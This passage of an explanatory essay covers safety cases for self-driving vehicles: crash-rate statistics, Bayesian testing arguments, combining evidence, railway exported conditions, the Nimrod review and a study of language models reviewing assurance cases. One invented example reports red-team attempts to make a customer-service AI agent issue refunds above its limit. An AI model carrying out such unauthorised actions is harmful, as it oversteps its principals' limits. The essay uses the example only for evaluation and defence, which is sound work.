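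Teoh and colleagues instead read companies' reports of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On this measure, Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. The judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree or all three discussed the case. The study also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, since the United States doesn't require companies to report mileage. Still, a separate team that handled unreported crashes differently also found a large reduction.

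*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. But this method can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers.

The method behind the company's page has passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. Together with that study, the newer figures support a claim along these lines:

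> Up to June 2026, on surface streets in its five operating areas, Waymo's driverless fleet had about 82 per cent fewer reported-injury crashes per mile than the average human-driven passenger vehicle on comparable streets.

The claim doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, or snow, which is rare in those cities. It also doesn't cover fatal crashes as a separate category, because Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody has good data on how far they drive.

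The claim also describes past releases taken together. If a new release drove 5 million miles and injured people twice as often as its predecessors, it would add only about three extra crashes to a total of 182, too few to notice in the combined rate. Waymo therefore uses its safety case, rather than this comparison, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. It treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

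### Using what engineers already believe

A developer usually has reasons to trust a vehicle before its first mile on the road. Bayesian inference lets the developer express these as a prior belief about the failure rate, which the test results then update to a posterior belief. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers can justify one in that much detail. When a test contains no failures, the unjustified details of the prior may determine the result.

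Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The developer needs to state only:

- an engineering goal, ε, which is better than the limit it wants to claim
- its confidence, θ, that the vehicle already meets that goal
- the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since tyres can burst however good the software is.

Many different priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim, so that no unstated optimism can enter. For a test without failures, the worst case puts probability θ on a failure rate exactly at the goal and the rest on a rate just above the limit, *p*. The confidence *c* after *n* trials is then given by:

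```
c / (1 - c)  =  θ / (1 - θ)  x  [ (1 - ε) / (1 - p) ]^n
```

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that wants to show its car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the manufacturer is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer, it needs 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million under the ordinary rule. If it is only 10 per cent confident, it needs 476 million.

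The shuttle's developer could use the same formula for its limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose its engineering goal is 1 failure in 10,000 encounters.

| Confidence before testing that the shuttle meets the goal | Encounters needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5,710 |
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 90 per cent | 830 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

In the last row, a developer who starts out 95 per cent sure needs no evidence from the road, so the dispute is over how the developer arrived at that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this prior confidence on simulations, verification of simple backup systems, and the history of similar products, including how many of those that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Industries with decades of records can try to estimate that proportion. Developers of learned driving software have far less history to draw on, which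 makes a prior of 90 per cent hard to defend unless a simpler, verified backup limits what the learned part can do.

The Bayesian version also changes what "95 per cent" means. Under the ordinary rule, it means that a system that does not meet the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. In the Bayesian version, it is the probability that this particular system meets the limit, given the prior. An assessor needs to know which meaning a safety case uses.

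The method is sometimes stricter. Under these assumptions, no amount of failure-free driving can support a limit stricter than the engineering goal. A fatality also greatly increases the mileage needed. To support a fatality rate of 4.12 per billion miles after one death, a manufacturer with 90 per cent prior confidence that its car meets the goal needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. The conservative prior allows that a car which meets its goal may be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the original belief.

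*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also describes the method and notes that it could reduce the testing a road vehicle needs to a feasible amount if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high.

The same approach can give partial credit for results from other conditions. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a vehicle has run without failures in winter and is about to run in summer, in the same city and with the same software. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. When added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter results raise confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 from about 84 to 90 per cent. Confidence levels off there because more winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

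Even slight doubt of this kind can add millions of miles of driving. Zhao and colleagues take the car that has completed its 69 million miles in one city and ask how far it must drive in a second. If the manufacturer is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more miles. If the manufacturer is 99 per cent sure, the car needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The second city can require more because the manufacturer had a strong prior for the first city but has only a weaker belief about how the two compare.

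### Why different kinds of evidence don't simply add up

A developer who can't drive far enough can combine road data with other evidence. Each kind of evidence can support something the others can't, but each also depends on an assumption.

| Kind of evidence | What it adds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Very large numbers of encounters, including dangerous ones | Simulated people, streets and sensors behave like real ones |
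| Track tests | The real vehicle in staged dangerous encounters | Mannequins and staged crossings resemble the route |
| Mathematical proof | Every case that the model allows | The model matches the software, and the requirement is right |
| Road data | Real people in their real proportions | The release and the route stay the same |

Simulation is the clearest example of the difference between the quantity of evidence and its relevance. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Simulating that many miles almost eliminates luck as an explanation for the results, but it does not show that the simulator is realistic. If the shuttle's developer is only 90 per cent sure that simulated pedestrians look real enough to the detector, running 10,000 simulated encounters gives it no reason to be more sure.

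Simulation and track tests are much better at refuting a claim than at supporting one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for. It crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver. Even if the simulated rate were a hundred times too high, the system would still crash about ten times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios, which are useful to a developer whatever the exact crash rate.

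Replaying accidents between human drivers can't test for the kinds of crash that only a machine would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat those human mistakes.

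Combining evidence works best when each kind measures a different step on the way to harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems in general, writes the expected loss from one kind of failure as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

Each factor needs its own evidence. Suppose the shuttle has a separate emergency brake, and the developer switches it off while collecting the 2,995 encounters. Those encounters support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the first factor. The developer then makes the main software ignore a mannequin 299 times, with the emergency brake switched on, and the brake stops the shuttle every time. This supports a limit of 1 in 100 on the second factor. Multiplied together, they give a limit of 1 collision in 100,000 encounters from about 3,300 trials. Testing the whole shuttle directly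 would take about 300,000. (The joint confidence is at least 90 per cent, because either of the two results could be wrong.)

The reduction in evidence needed depends on whether the staged failures resemble real ones. On the track, the main software ignores a clearly visible mannequin, but in service it will mostly miss people who are hard to see, and the emergency brake may miss them too. The second factor is the chance that the brake fails when the main software has already failed, and tests with an ordinary mannequin in good light provide little evidence about that.

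Shared weaknesses also limit how far one kind of evidence can back up another. Suppose a simulation and a track test each have about a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault in the detector. If they miss faults independently, both will miss this one about 1 per cent of the time. But suppose the team designed both tests around the same list of pedestrian types, and there is an 8 per cent chance that the list omits the people the detector fails to recognise, such as wheelchair users. Both tests would then miss the fault about 8 per cent of the time, so adding the second test would reduce the chance of missing it only from about 10 per cent to about 8.

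A third test from the same list would hardly help. The developer would learn more from a few hundred crossings that someone else chose, or from watching who uses Route A.

### Putting a number on a whole argument

The calculations so far concern single claims, but a full safety case may contain hundreds, and some researchers want to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. A recent example is the method from Herd and colleagues, whose treatment of assumptions was described earlier. It assigns belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each element, then combines these assessments according to how the elements support a claim. It multiplies the assessments of sub-claims that must all be true. When several sources support the same claim, it adds their evidence together if they are independent and averages it if they overlap.

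Adding the evidence from two sources can give a higher belief than averaging it. In Subjective Logic, with *r* results in favour, *s* against and the usual weight of 2 for prior ignorance, belief is r / (r + s + 2). Eight favourable results and none against give a belief of 0.80. If a second source supplies eight more favourable results, the total is 16 and belief rises to 0.89. If the second source has only analysed the same eight results again, averaging correctly keeps belief at 0.80. An engineer who overlooks the overlap and adds them counts the same data twice. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that developers often violate the assumption of independence, for instance when several measures use the same data or the same AI model, and they leave a systematic treatment for later work.

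An engineer might also misuse the counting formula by entering TR-118's 800 successes as 800 pieces of evidence for PER-03, which gives a belief of 0.998. That is a reasonable belief that the software will detect the next mannequin, but PER-03 is a much stronger claim, about how rarely the software misses anyone.

In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed earlier methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that the methods could give implausible results. The methods' supporters had usually offered a worked example with a sensible answer, but had not tested whether the numbers could be trusted in practice.

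In the worked example from Herd and colleagues, goal G2 rests on two lower goals, G4 and G5, and G5 has no evidence. With full belief in the evidence elsewhere, G2 still receives a belief of 0.91, because the example treats G4 and G5 as independent sources for the same claim, so the lack of evidence for G5 does not reduce the support from G4. If an analyst instead read the strategy connecting them to G2 as requiring both goals to be true, G2's belief would fall to about 0.3, even though the diagram and the evidence would be the same.

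The argument's length also affects belief in its top goal. Each step in the example adds a small doubt, so that belief is only 0.86 even with perfect evidence. A developer could raise it by leaving out an intermediate step, but the argument would then be harder to check.

Defenders of numerical methods have a partial reply. Herd and colleagues require analysts to state how strongly each step supports the next, so a reviewer can see the judgement behind a surprising number and challenge it. An analyst can also change one input at a time to find out which part of the argument matters most, which is useful even if nobody believes the final figure. But Herd and colleagues don't test their method against the outcomes of real projects either, so Graydon and Holloway's main criticism still applies. They also report that few practitioners use quantitative methods, mainly because these take more effort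 and come with too little guidance.

Rushby prefers that the upper steps of an argument follow logically, with engineers weighing probabilities only where evidence supports the lowest claims. The doubt in the top claim is then no greater than the sum of the doubts in the lowest claims, whether or not those doubts are independent. This approach is safe but demanding, because 95 per cent confidence in an argument with 100 equally doubtful lowest claims would require 99.95 per cent confidence in each, which few tests can supply.

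Srivastava rejects an overall score. R-BED keeps evidence about technical failures, safeguards and consequences in separate groups, so that a strong result in one can't make up for a missing result in another. For the shuttle, a million simulated crossings would not compensate for an untested emergency brake. Srivastava states that R-BED has no empirical validation yet, so it is unknown whether it leads to better decisions than a single score.

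## How assessors judge qualified and unqualified claims

Suppose the shuttle's developer has collected 3,000 daylight encounters without a failure, slightly more than its claim needs, and gives its safety case to an assessor. The assessor's next step depends on how the developer worded the claim.

If the claim is "The shuttle is safe for pedestrians", the assessor can't tell when the evidence is complete. The claim covers night, snow and every road the shuttle might ever use, so the assessor can always reasonably ask for more evidence. One collision in any of those conditions would also count against the claim. If the developer replies that "safe" never meant "perfect", the assessor has to ask what failure rate it did mean, because otherwise nobody can say which failures would refute the claim. Any answer the developer gives begins to qualify the claim.

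The qualified claim takes longer to read, but the assessor can break it into four questions and answer each one.

| Question | "The shuttle is safe for pedestrians" | The qualified shuttle claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true within its limits? | It has no limits, so no amount of evidence is clearly enough | 3,000 suitable encounters without a failure are enough |
| Are the limits justified? | There is nothing to examine | The assessor compares them with the route, the timetable and the people who use the road |
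| Will use stay inside them? | Every use is inside | The assessor looks for whatever stops the shuttle at dusk or in rain |
| Who meets the conditions it depends on? | The claim names no conditions | The assessor looks for a named person or company for each one |

The answers usually come from different documents. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for reviewing the safety cases of self-driving vehicle trials, separates a system safety case from an operational one. The system case covers the vehicle and its software, and a developer can reuse it for several trials in the same ODD. The operational case covers one trial in one place, including the route, the safety driver and other road users. An assessor of the shuttle would look mainly in the system case for the failure rate and in the operational case for the rule that ends the service at dusk.

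Reviewers may also know things about the limits that the developer doesn't. Zenzic suggests that they tell the developer about school locations and opening times, bus routes and known accident blackspots. A highway authority that knows about the school crossing on Route A could point out that the test encounters included too few children.

### A failure after dark

At 17:40 one December evening, after dark, the shuttle fails to yield to a man crossing the road. He jumps back and nobody is hurt. On any ordinary reading, this refutes the unqualified claim "The shuttle is safe for pedestrians", but not the qualified claim, which covers only daylight.

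The assessor still has to ask why the shuttle was running in the dark. Someone may have written a winter timetable without reading the claim, or a light sensor may have failed. The developer's companion claim about stopping covers rain but not darkness, so nothing in the safety case shows that the shuttle will stop at nightfall. The assessor should therefore refuse to accept the case for service, even though the main claim may be true.

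The assessor also needs to know whether darkness caused the failure. If the logs show that the detector registered the man clearly and the planning software wrongly predicted that he would wait, the same error could happen at noon. The failure would still not count as a daylight encounter, but it would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

Failures near the boundary are harder to handle. If the shuttle had failed at dusk, the developer would have had a strong reason to classify the encounter as night, because one failure among the 3,000 daylight encounters would support a limit of only about 1 in 630, and the developer would have to keep testing. The developer should therefore define daylight before the tests begin, for example by a light meter reading, and someone who doesn't know the result of an encounter should decide whether it counts as daylight.

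### Conditions that someone else must meet

The night failure happened because the claim depended on a condition that the developer couldn't enforce. The developer can write "daylight only", but the operator sets the timetable. A condition that a supplier's claim depends on, but that whoever integrates or operates the system must meet, is called an exported condition.

Railways have a formal procedure for such conditions. The European standard for electronic signalling systems, EN 50129, calls them safety-related application conditions. NEN (2018), the Dutch edition of the standard, describes how one company passes them to the next. CENELEC (2009) used the term "exported constraints" in a guide that the 2018 edition replaced.

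A supplier that makes signalling equipment for general sale doesn't know which station will use it, so it has to make assumptions about the surroundings, the connections to other equipment and the related hazards. Under the standard, the supplier must turn each assumption into an application condition, unless it shows that the user's own processes already deal with it. The supplier records these conditions in its safety case, together with any instructions for configuring, starting, maintaining and disposing of the equipment.

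The conditions then pass through up to three kinds of safety case. A generic product case covers equipment that could be installed anywhere. A generic application case covers a class of uses, such as the control of points and signals at similar stations. A specific application case covers one real installation. In one of the standard's examples, the case for a single station relies on a generic application, which relies on a generic signal actuator. The station's engineers can refer to the earlier assessments without repeating them, but they have to deal with the conditions attached to those assessments.

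Engineers can close a condition in two ways. They can show that the installation meets it, using design data, manufacturing records and site tests. Otherwise they must pass it correctly to the people who will operate and maintain the installation, and those people must follow the procedures after handover. One railway can rely on another's acceptance of a generic product, but the standard doesn't allow this for a specific application. This restriction makes sense because checking the conditions at one station reveals little about whether they hold at the next.

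BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) is the new edition of the procedure and replaces the 2018 text. It keeps the three kinds of safety case, and its list of significant changes doesn't mention application conditions. Countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards.

The car industry has a similar arrangement for parts that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind, which ISO 26262 calls "safety elements out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the safety requirements the part will have to meet and about the rest of the vehicle. The company that builds the part into a vehicle then compares those assumptions with the real design. If one is false, the company must show that the difference doesn't matter for safety, change the vehicle, or have the part changed.

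For the shuttle, a register of exported conditions might contain these invented entries:

| Condition | Set by | To be met by | How it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loaded shuttle weighs at most 3.2 tonnes | Brake supplier | Developer | A weight sensor prevents departure above the limit, and a test report confirms it |
| Images reach the detector within 50 milliseconds | Camera supplier | Developer | Measurements on release 4.2 |
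| Someone cleans the lenses every day | Camera supplier | Operator | A duty in the maintenance plan, with a daily log |
| The shuttle runs only in daylight | Developer | Operator | A line in the manual, but nobody has checked the timetable |

The developer can close the first two conditions before the service starts. The operator must meet the other two for as long as the shuttle runs, so the assessor has to check that somebody has accepted these duties and can carry them out. In the last row, the developer passed on the condition by printing it in a manual, but the person who wrote the timetable never saw it.

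Some conditions are impossible to meet in an autonomous vehicle. A brake controller designed for ordinary cars might switch on a warning light when it loses pressure. Its supplier assumes the driver will see the light and slow down, but a driverless shuttle has no driver. If the supplier wrote this assumption down, the shuttle's developer can connect the warning to the driving software instead. But if the supplier left it out because it seemed obvious, both companies' safety cases could look complete while the hazard remained.

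### What an assessor's verdict covers

The word "qualified" can describe either a claim or a verdict on it. A developer qualifies a claim by stating its limits. An assessor gives a qualified verdict by accepting a claim with reservations or conditions, much as an auditor may approve a company's accounts except for one item.

An assessor can accept a qualified claim without conditions, or an unqualified claim with them. For example, an assessor might accept the unqualified claim "The shuttle is safe for pedestrians" on condition that an attendant stays aboard for the first three months. That limit then appears only in the assessor's letter, so anyone who copies the claim from the safety case will leave it out. The developer should add the assessor's conditions to the claim.

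Under Zenzic's guidance, reviewers "accept" that a trial may go ahead, but they do not certify that it is safe, and the organisation running the trial remains responsible for it. The reviewers include insurers, landowners and highway authorities, many of whom aren't experts in the technology. They make a high-level check that the organisation has been diligent. If something is missing, they send their concerns back and the organisation revises the case. Zenzic recommends that reviewers be independent of the trial where practicable, and otherwise suggests giving the review to a person or department without ties to the project.

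EN 50129 is stricter because a railway company can accept a signalling system only after it receives both the safety case and a separate report by an independent assessor. When a company announces that reviewers have "accepted" its safety case, they could have done either kind of examination, so readers need to know who the reviewers were and what they checked.

R-BED, the evaluation method Srivastava proposed in a preprint dated November 2026, uses more precise terms. Each important claim receives one of four verdicts. The examples are invented.

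| Verdict | Meaning | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (bounded) | The evidence is adequate for the stated versions, conditions and period only | No failures in 3,000 suitable encounters |
| Refuted | The evidence shows that the system breaks a required condition | The shuttle moves off with its doors open, which a requirement forbids |
| Unresolved | Something crucial about the evidence is inadequate, such as its amount, relevance or independence | Two failures in 3,000 encounters |
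| Not applicable | A written justification explains why the claim doesn't apply | A claim about towing a trailer, for a shuttle with no tow bar |

When a claim sets a maximum rate, Srivastava requires the developer to fix that rate before testing. The test supports the claim only if its upper confidence limit is no higher than the maximum. In a test of 3,000 encounters, the shuttle claim is therefore supported only if there are no failures. But one failure doesn't refute the claim, since a shuttle with exactly the maximum rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail three times on average. It would take seven failures to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above the maximum. One to six failures leave the claim unresolved, and an assessor who could only report "pass" or "fail" would have to misreport that result.

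Under R-BED, an unresolved claim doesn't count as safe. A developer can't fully deploy a system with an unresolved claim connected to severe or irreversible harm. It may run a restricted service, but only if a separate, tested control protects people from that harm. Running a shuttle only on Tuesdays, for example, would put fewer people at risk, but each person who crossed in front of it would be in as much danger as before. An emergency brake that worked independently of the main software could satisfy the rule.

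Srivastava also separates the test result, the verdict and the deployment decision. His example is an imaginary customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 25 attempts to force a refund above the permitted amount, none succeeds, but the upper limit on the success rate is 13.7 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold, so the claim is unresolved. After the developer adds a new control, an independent reviewer runs 60 attempts and none succeeds. The upper limit falls to 6 per cent and the claim is supported. The agent still gets only a limited pilot, because another claim, that it never completes an unauthorised refund, has no evidence from realistic use.

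The method also grades how independent the source of the evidence is:

- **I0:** the team that builds or operates the system
- **I1:** a separate team that reports to the same managers
- **I2:** an independent part of the same organisation, with its own line of reporting
- **I3:** an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome.

Evidence from level I0 alone is not enough where severe or irreversible harm is possible. Level I3 is harder to reach than it looks, because the developer usually pays the outside assessor, and an assessor who hopes for another contract has some commercial interest in a favorable result. Srivastava points out that independence doesn't make evidence correct.

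Nobody has yet run the seven studies that Srivastava proposes to test R-BED. One would check whether reviewers agree about these verdicts more often than they would by chance, and another whether independent testers find failures that developers miss.

### Compliance with a standard

An assessor can also ask whether the developer followed the relevant standard. This is a different question from whether the system is safe, and it is often easier to answer, but assessors may confuse the two.

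In *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification*, Guerra and Sheridan (2014) compare process-based and product-based justification, using their experience at Adelard of assessing computer-based instruments for British nuclear plants. In a process-based justification, the developer shows that it followed the methods a standard prescribes for a given level of integrity. In a product-based justification, the developer makes claims about how the instrument behaves, such as its accuracy, response time and tolerance of bad inputs, and supports each claim with evidence about the instrument itself.

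The process-based approach is weak because good methods don't guarantee a good product. Guerra and Sheridan explain that it's often infeasible to justify a link between the prescribed techniques and a particular failure rate. The approach can also reject good products. For example, an instrument may have worked well for twenty years, but its maker followed the practices of the day, has lost some of the documents and no longer employs its designers. An assessor who only checks clauses would have to fail it. An assessor using a product-based approach could examine the software, test the instrument and study the faults users have reported.

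Yet the product-based approach also needs some evidence about process. Guerra and Sheridan describe an instrument whose maker had no disciplined way of tracking versions. Its test results looked promising, but nobody could be sure which version had been tested. An assessor therefore has to understand how the developer worked and be confident in its version control before relying on any test. Guerra and Sheridan recommend using both approaches together, even for systems that need only modest reliability. Their four cases are composites adapted from real assessments, so they show how problems arise but not how often.

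British nuclear regulators already ask for both kinds of evidence. Under the principles that Guerra and Sheridan quote, the developer must show "production excellence", which includes following current standards and testing every function. A team independent of the supplier must also check the finished software and assess the tests. If the development process has weaknesses, the developer must take measures aimed at those weaknesses, and adding more evidence of another kind would not be enough.

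Learned components may not be able to comply fully with existing safety standards. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, describe IEC TR 5469, a technical report that sorts AI technology by how well those standards fit it. Class 1 technology, such as a fixed set of rules, can meet them in full. Class 2 technology, such as a learned system that recognises other ships, can't meet them in full, but engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. Barker and colleagues propose using such methods to produce evidence about the AI in autonomous ships. They state that this evidence would go into a safety case and not replace one.

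A certificate that the shuttle's developer followed a standard when training the detector would support a claim about the developer's working methods. It would also give the assessor some reason to trust the test results. But it couldn't show that the shuttle fails to yield in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, because no clause of the standard mentions Route A.

### The case for the defence

The strongest criticism of safety cases is that writing one invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in 2011. A developer writes a safety case to show that its system is safe, usually after spending a lot of money on the system and often with a launch date approaching. Leveson thinks safety engineers should instead try to show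 that the system is unsafe, because they are more likely to find hazards if they are looking for them.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers.

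Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Their belief was an unqualified claim based on the aircraft's field record, but part of that record predated its air-to-air refuelling equipment. An assessor would have found this gap by asking which version of the aircraft the record covered.

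In the documents, BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", but the case was approved despite these warnings. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, failed to do so properly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more practical, and to call them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong.

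Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that the Nimrod case was badly done, and that no method works if its users don't take it seriously. But Leveson argues that the form of a safety case encourages careless work. One bad case isn't enough to show whether she is right, because careless authors can also produce a bad hazard analysis.

Stating limits on a claim only partly guards against developer bias. A stated threshold makes it clear what result would refute the claim, and if the developer fixes it before testing, an unwelcome result is harder to explain away. But a biased developer can still stop looking for hazards once the test results are good.

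### Recording reasons for doubt

The most developed reply to this criticism is Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It makes the search for objections part of the case. Authors and reviewers record each reason for doubting a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence as a "defeater". The developer must then answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

Defeaters come in two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is an argument that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence or reasoning doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. If a shuttle drives at a woman with a pushchair, that rebuts the claim that it always yields. If the test mannequins moved more slowly than real pedestrians, that undercuts the evidence from the track tests. A rebutting defeater may require the developer to change the shuttle, while an undercutting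 one may require a better test.

A few invented entries for the shuttle might look like this:

```
D1  Undercuts the encounter count
    The people scoring the videos knew that 3,000 clean results were needed.
    Answer: a second team rescored 600 videos without knowing the target
            and agreed on every failure.
    Status: answered

D2  Undercuts the encounter count
    The log may omit encounters in which the software crashed.
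    Answer: none yet
    Status: open

D3  Rebuts the claim that the shuttle stays inside its limits
    It ran at 17:40 in December.
    Answer: a light sensor now prevents departure after dusk;
            tests of the sensor are not complete.
    Status: open
```

The answer to D1 is weaker than it looks. If the first team recorded no failures among those 600 videos, the second team's agreement means only that it saw none either. Both teams may also have used the same vague rule about what counts as yielding. An assessor should read answers like this as critically as the original argument.

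Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence favours a claim over the alternatives. The shuttle should be likely to pass a test if it is safe and likely to fail it if it is dangerous. A shuttle that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 100 without a failure, but one that fails once in 200 still has a 61 per cent chance. A developer who wants good news may read too much into 100 successes, which hardly help to tell the two shuttles apart.

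Bloomfield and Rushby aim for what they call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This standard is demanding because a reviewer who can't think of any more objections may still have missed some.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) try to make the search more systematic in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0*. Most of the team work at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve, a British self-driving software company. They address "end-to-end" driving, in which a single learned system handles the whole task, so engineers can't examine detection and planning separately.

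One approach divides a vehicle's development into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment) and splits each phase into the steps of its development cycle. Each step is then examined under six headings that quality engineers in manufacturing use to look for the causes of defects: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. For each combination of step and heading, the developer records the claims, evidence and possible defeaters in a spreadsheet, which a tool can then use to draw diagrams.

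For the shuttle's encounter tests, the heading "man" might lead assessors to the problem of the scorers in D1, "measurement" to D2, and "environment" to the worry that all 3,000 encounters took place in summer. For a learned system, "material" could naturally cover the training data. A fixed list of headings makes it harder to forget a whole category of objections.

Chen and colleagues describe handling defeaters in practice and confirmation bias as continuing limitations of Assurance 2.0. One reason is that if the developer's own team writes the defeaters, it may choose ones it already knows how to answer. A safety case with 200 answered defeaters could be less trustworthy than one with 20 that came from a hostile outsider. Recording an objection also does nothing unless someone has to act on it. The Nimrod safety case listed its open hazards, and the people responsible still accepted it.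 A list of defeaters therefore needs a rule like the one in R-BED, under which certain open entries prevent deployment, and an assessor who is free to apply it.

### Does review find the flaws?

Safety cases depend on assessors noticing what is wrong, but there is little evidence about how often they do. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the difficulties. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and if the argument is hard to find, they may comment mainly on the presentation.

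The British safety researcher Tim Kelly proposed reviewing a safety case in four stages. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks that it follows the rules of the notation, checks that it includes enough information for a reader to understand it, and then looks for reasons why it might be wrong. The last stage matters most for safety, and the order is meant to ensure that the reviewer understands the argument before criticising it.

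Finished safety cases can still contain flaws. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, two about European airspace and one about a Swiss site for nuclear waste, and reported fallacies in them. Earlier checks had therefore missed some faults, but the study does not show what share they caught.

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review assurance cases. They gave four models four cases, including one for a pump that delivers pain relief and one for a component of Baidu's Apollo driving system. Each model reviewed each case at each of Kelly's four stages, five times with each of three styles of instruction, for a total of 960 reviews. The simplest style described the task, the second added step-by-step guidance, and the third also included an example of a human review.

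One of the researchers then rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), following guidelines agreed with a colleague. The last column gives only the usefulness rating for the stage where the models had to criticise the argument.

| Model | Simple instructions | Step-by-step guidance | Guidance and example | Usefulness of criticism, with guidance and example |
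|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 | 3.55 |

Guidance helped every model, but the good averages were due in large part to how informative the reviews were. The models explained their objections clearly, but their criticisms of the argument were only moderately useful, and an assessor most needs help at that stage.

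The models made some basic mistakes. The pump's safety case had two goals labelled G3. One of them, about delivering too much of the drug, had no support, which DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked support, although the other had evidence beneath it. All the models missed some unsupported goals and some duplicate labels. They also reported documents as missing when the researchers hadn't provided them, which would waste the time of an engineer who had those documents.

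The models also scored the correctness of the assurance cases themselves on a five-point scale. Their average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models showed little agreement beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve values were below zero. This measure can understate how close the scores were, because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as complete disagreement, just like scores of 1 and 5. Even so, a developer who received a good score from one of these models would have little reason to expect the same from another.

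The study can't show what proportion of flaws the models found. Companies keep most real safety cases confidential, so Yu and colleagues had no public set of cases with a complete list of known faults. They also acknowledge that a single person's ratings are open to bias. Newer models have since replaced all four. They conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them, which is reasonable on their evidence, though they didn't compare the models with human reviewers.

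A better test would use safety cases with deliberately planted flaws. Srivastava recommends a similar test for people who supervise AI systems, which involves seeding errors into their normal workload and counting how many they catch. Researchers could take ten sound safety cases, add faults such as a test of the wrong release or a condition that nobody has agreed to meet, and give them to reviewers who don't know where the faults are. They could also include some unaltered cases to measure how often reviewers object to sound arguments.

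## What regulators ask a safety case to show

So far the shuttle's developer has been free to choose its own claim, limits and assessor. Governments increasingly make these choices for vehicles on public roads, and some now require a safety case before they let a vehicle drive itself.

### The two UN regulations

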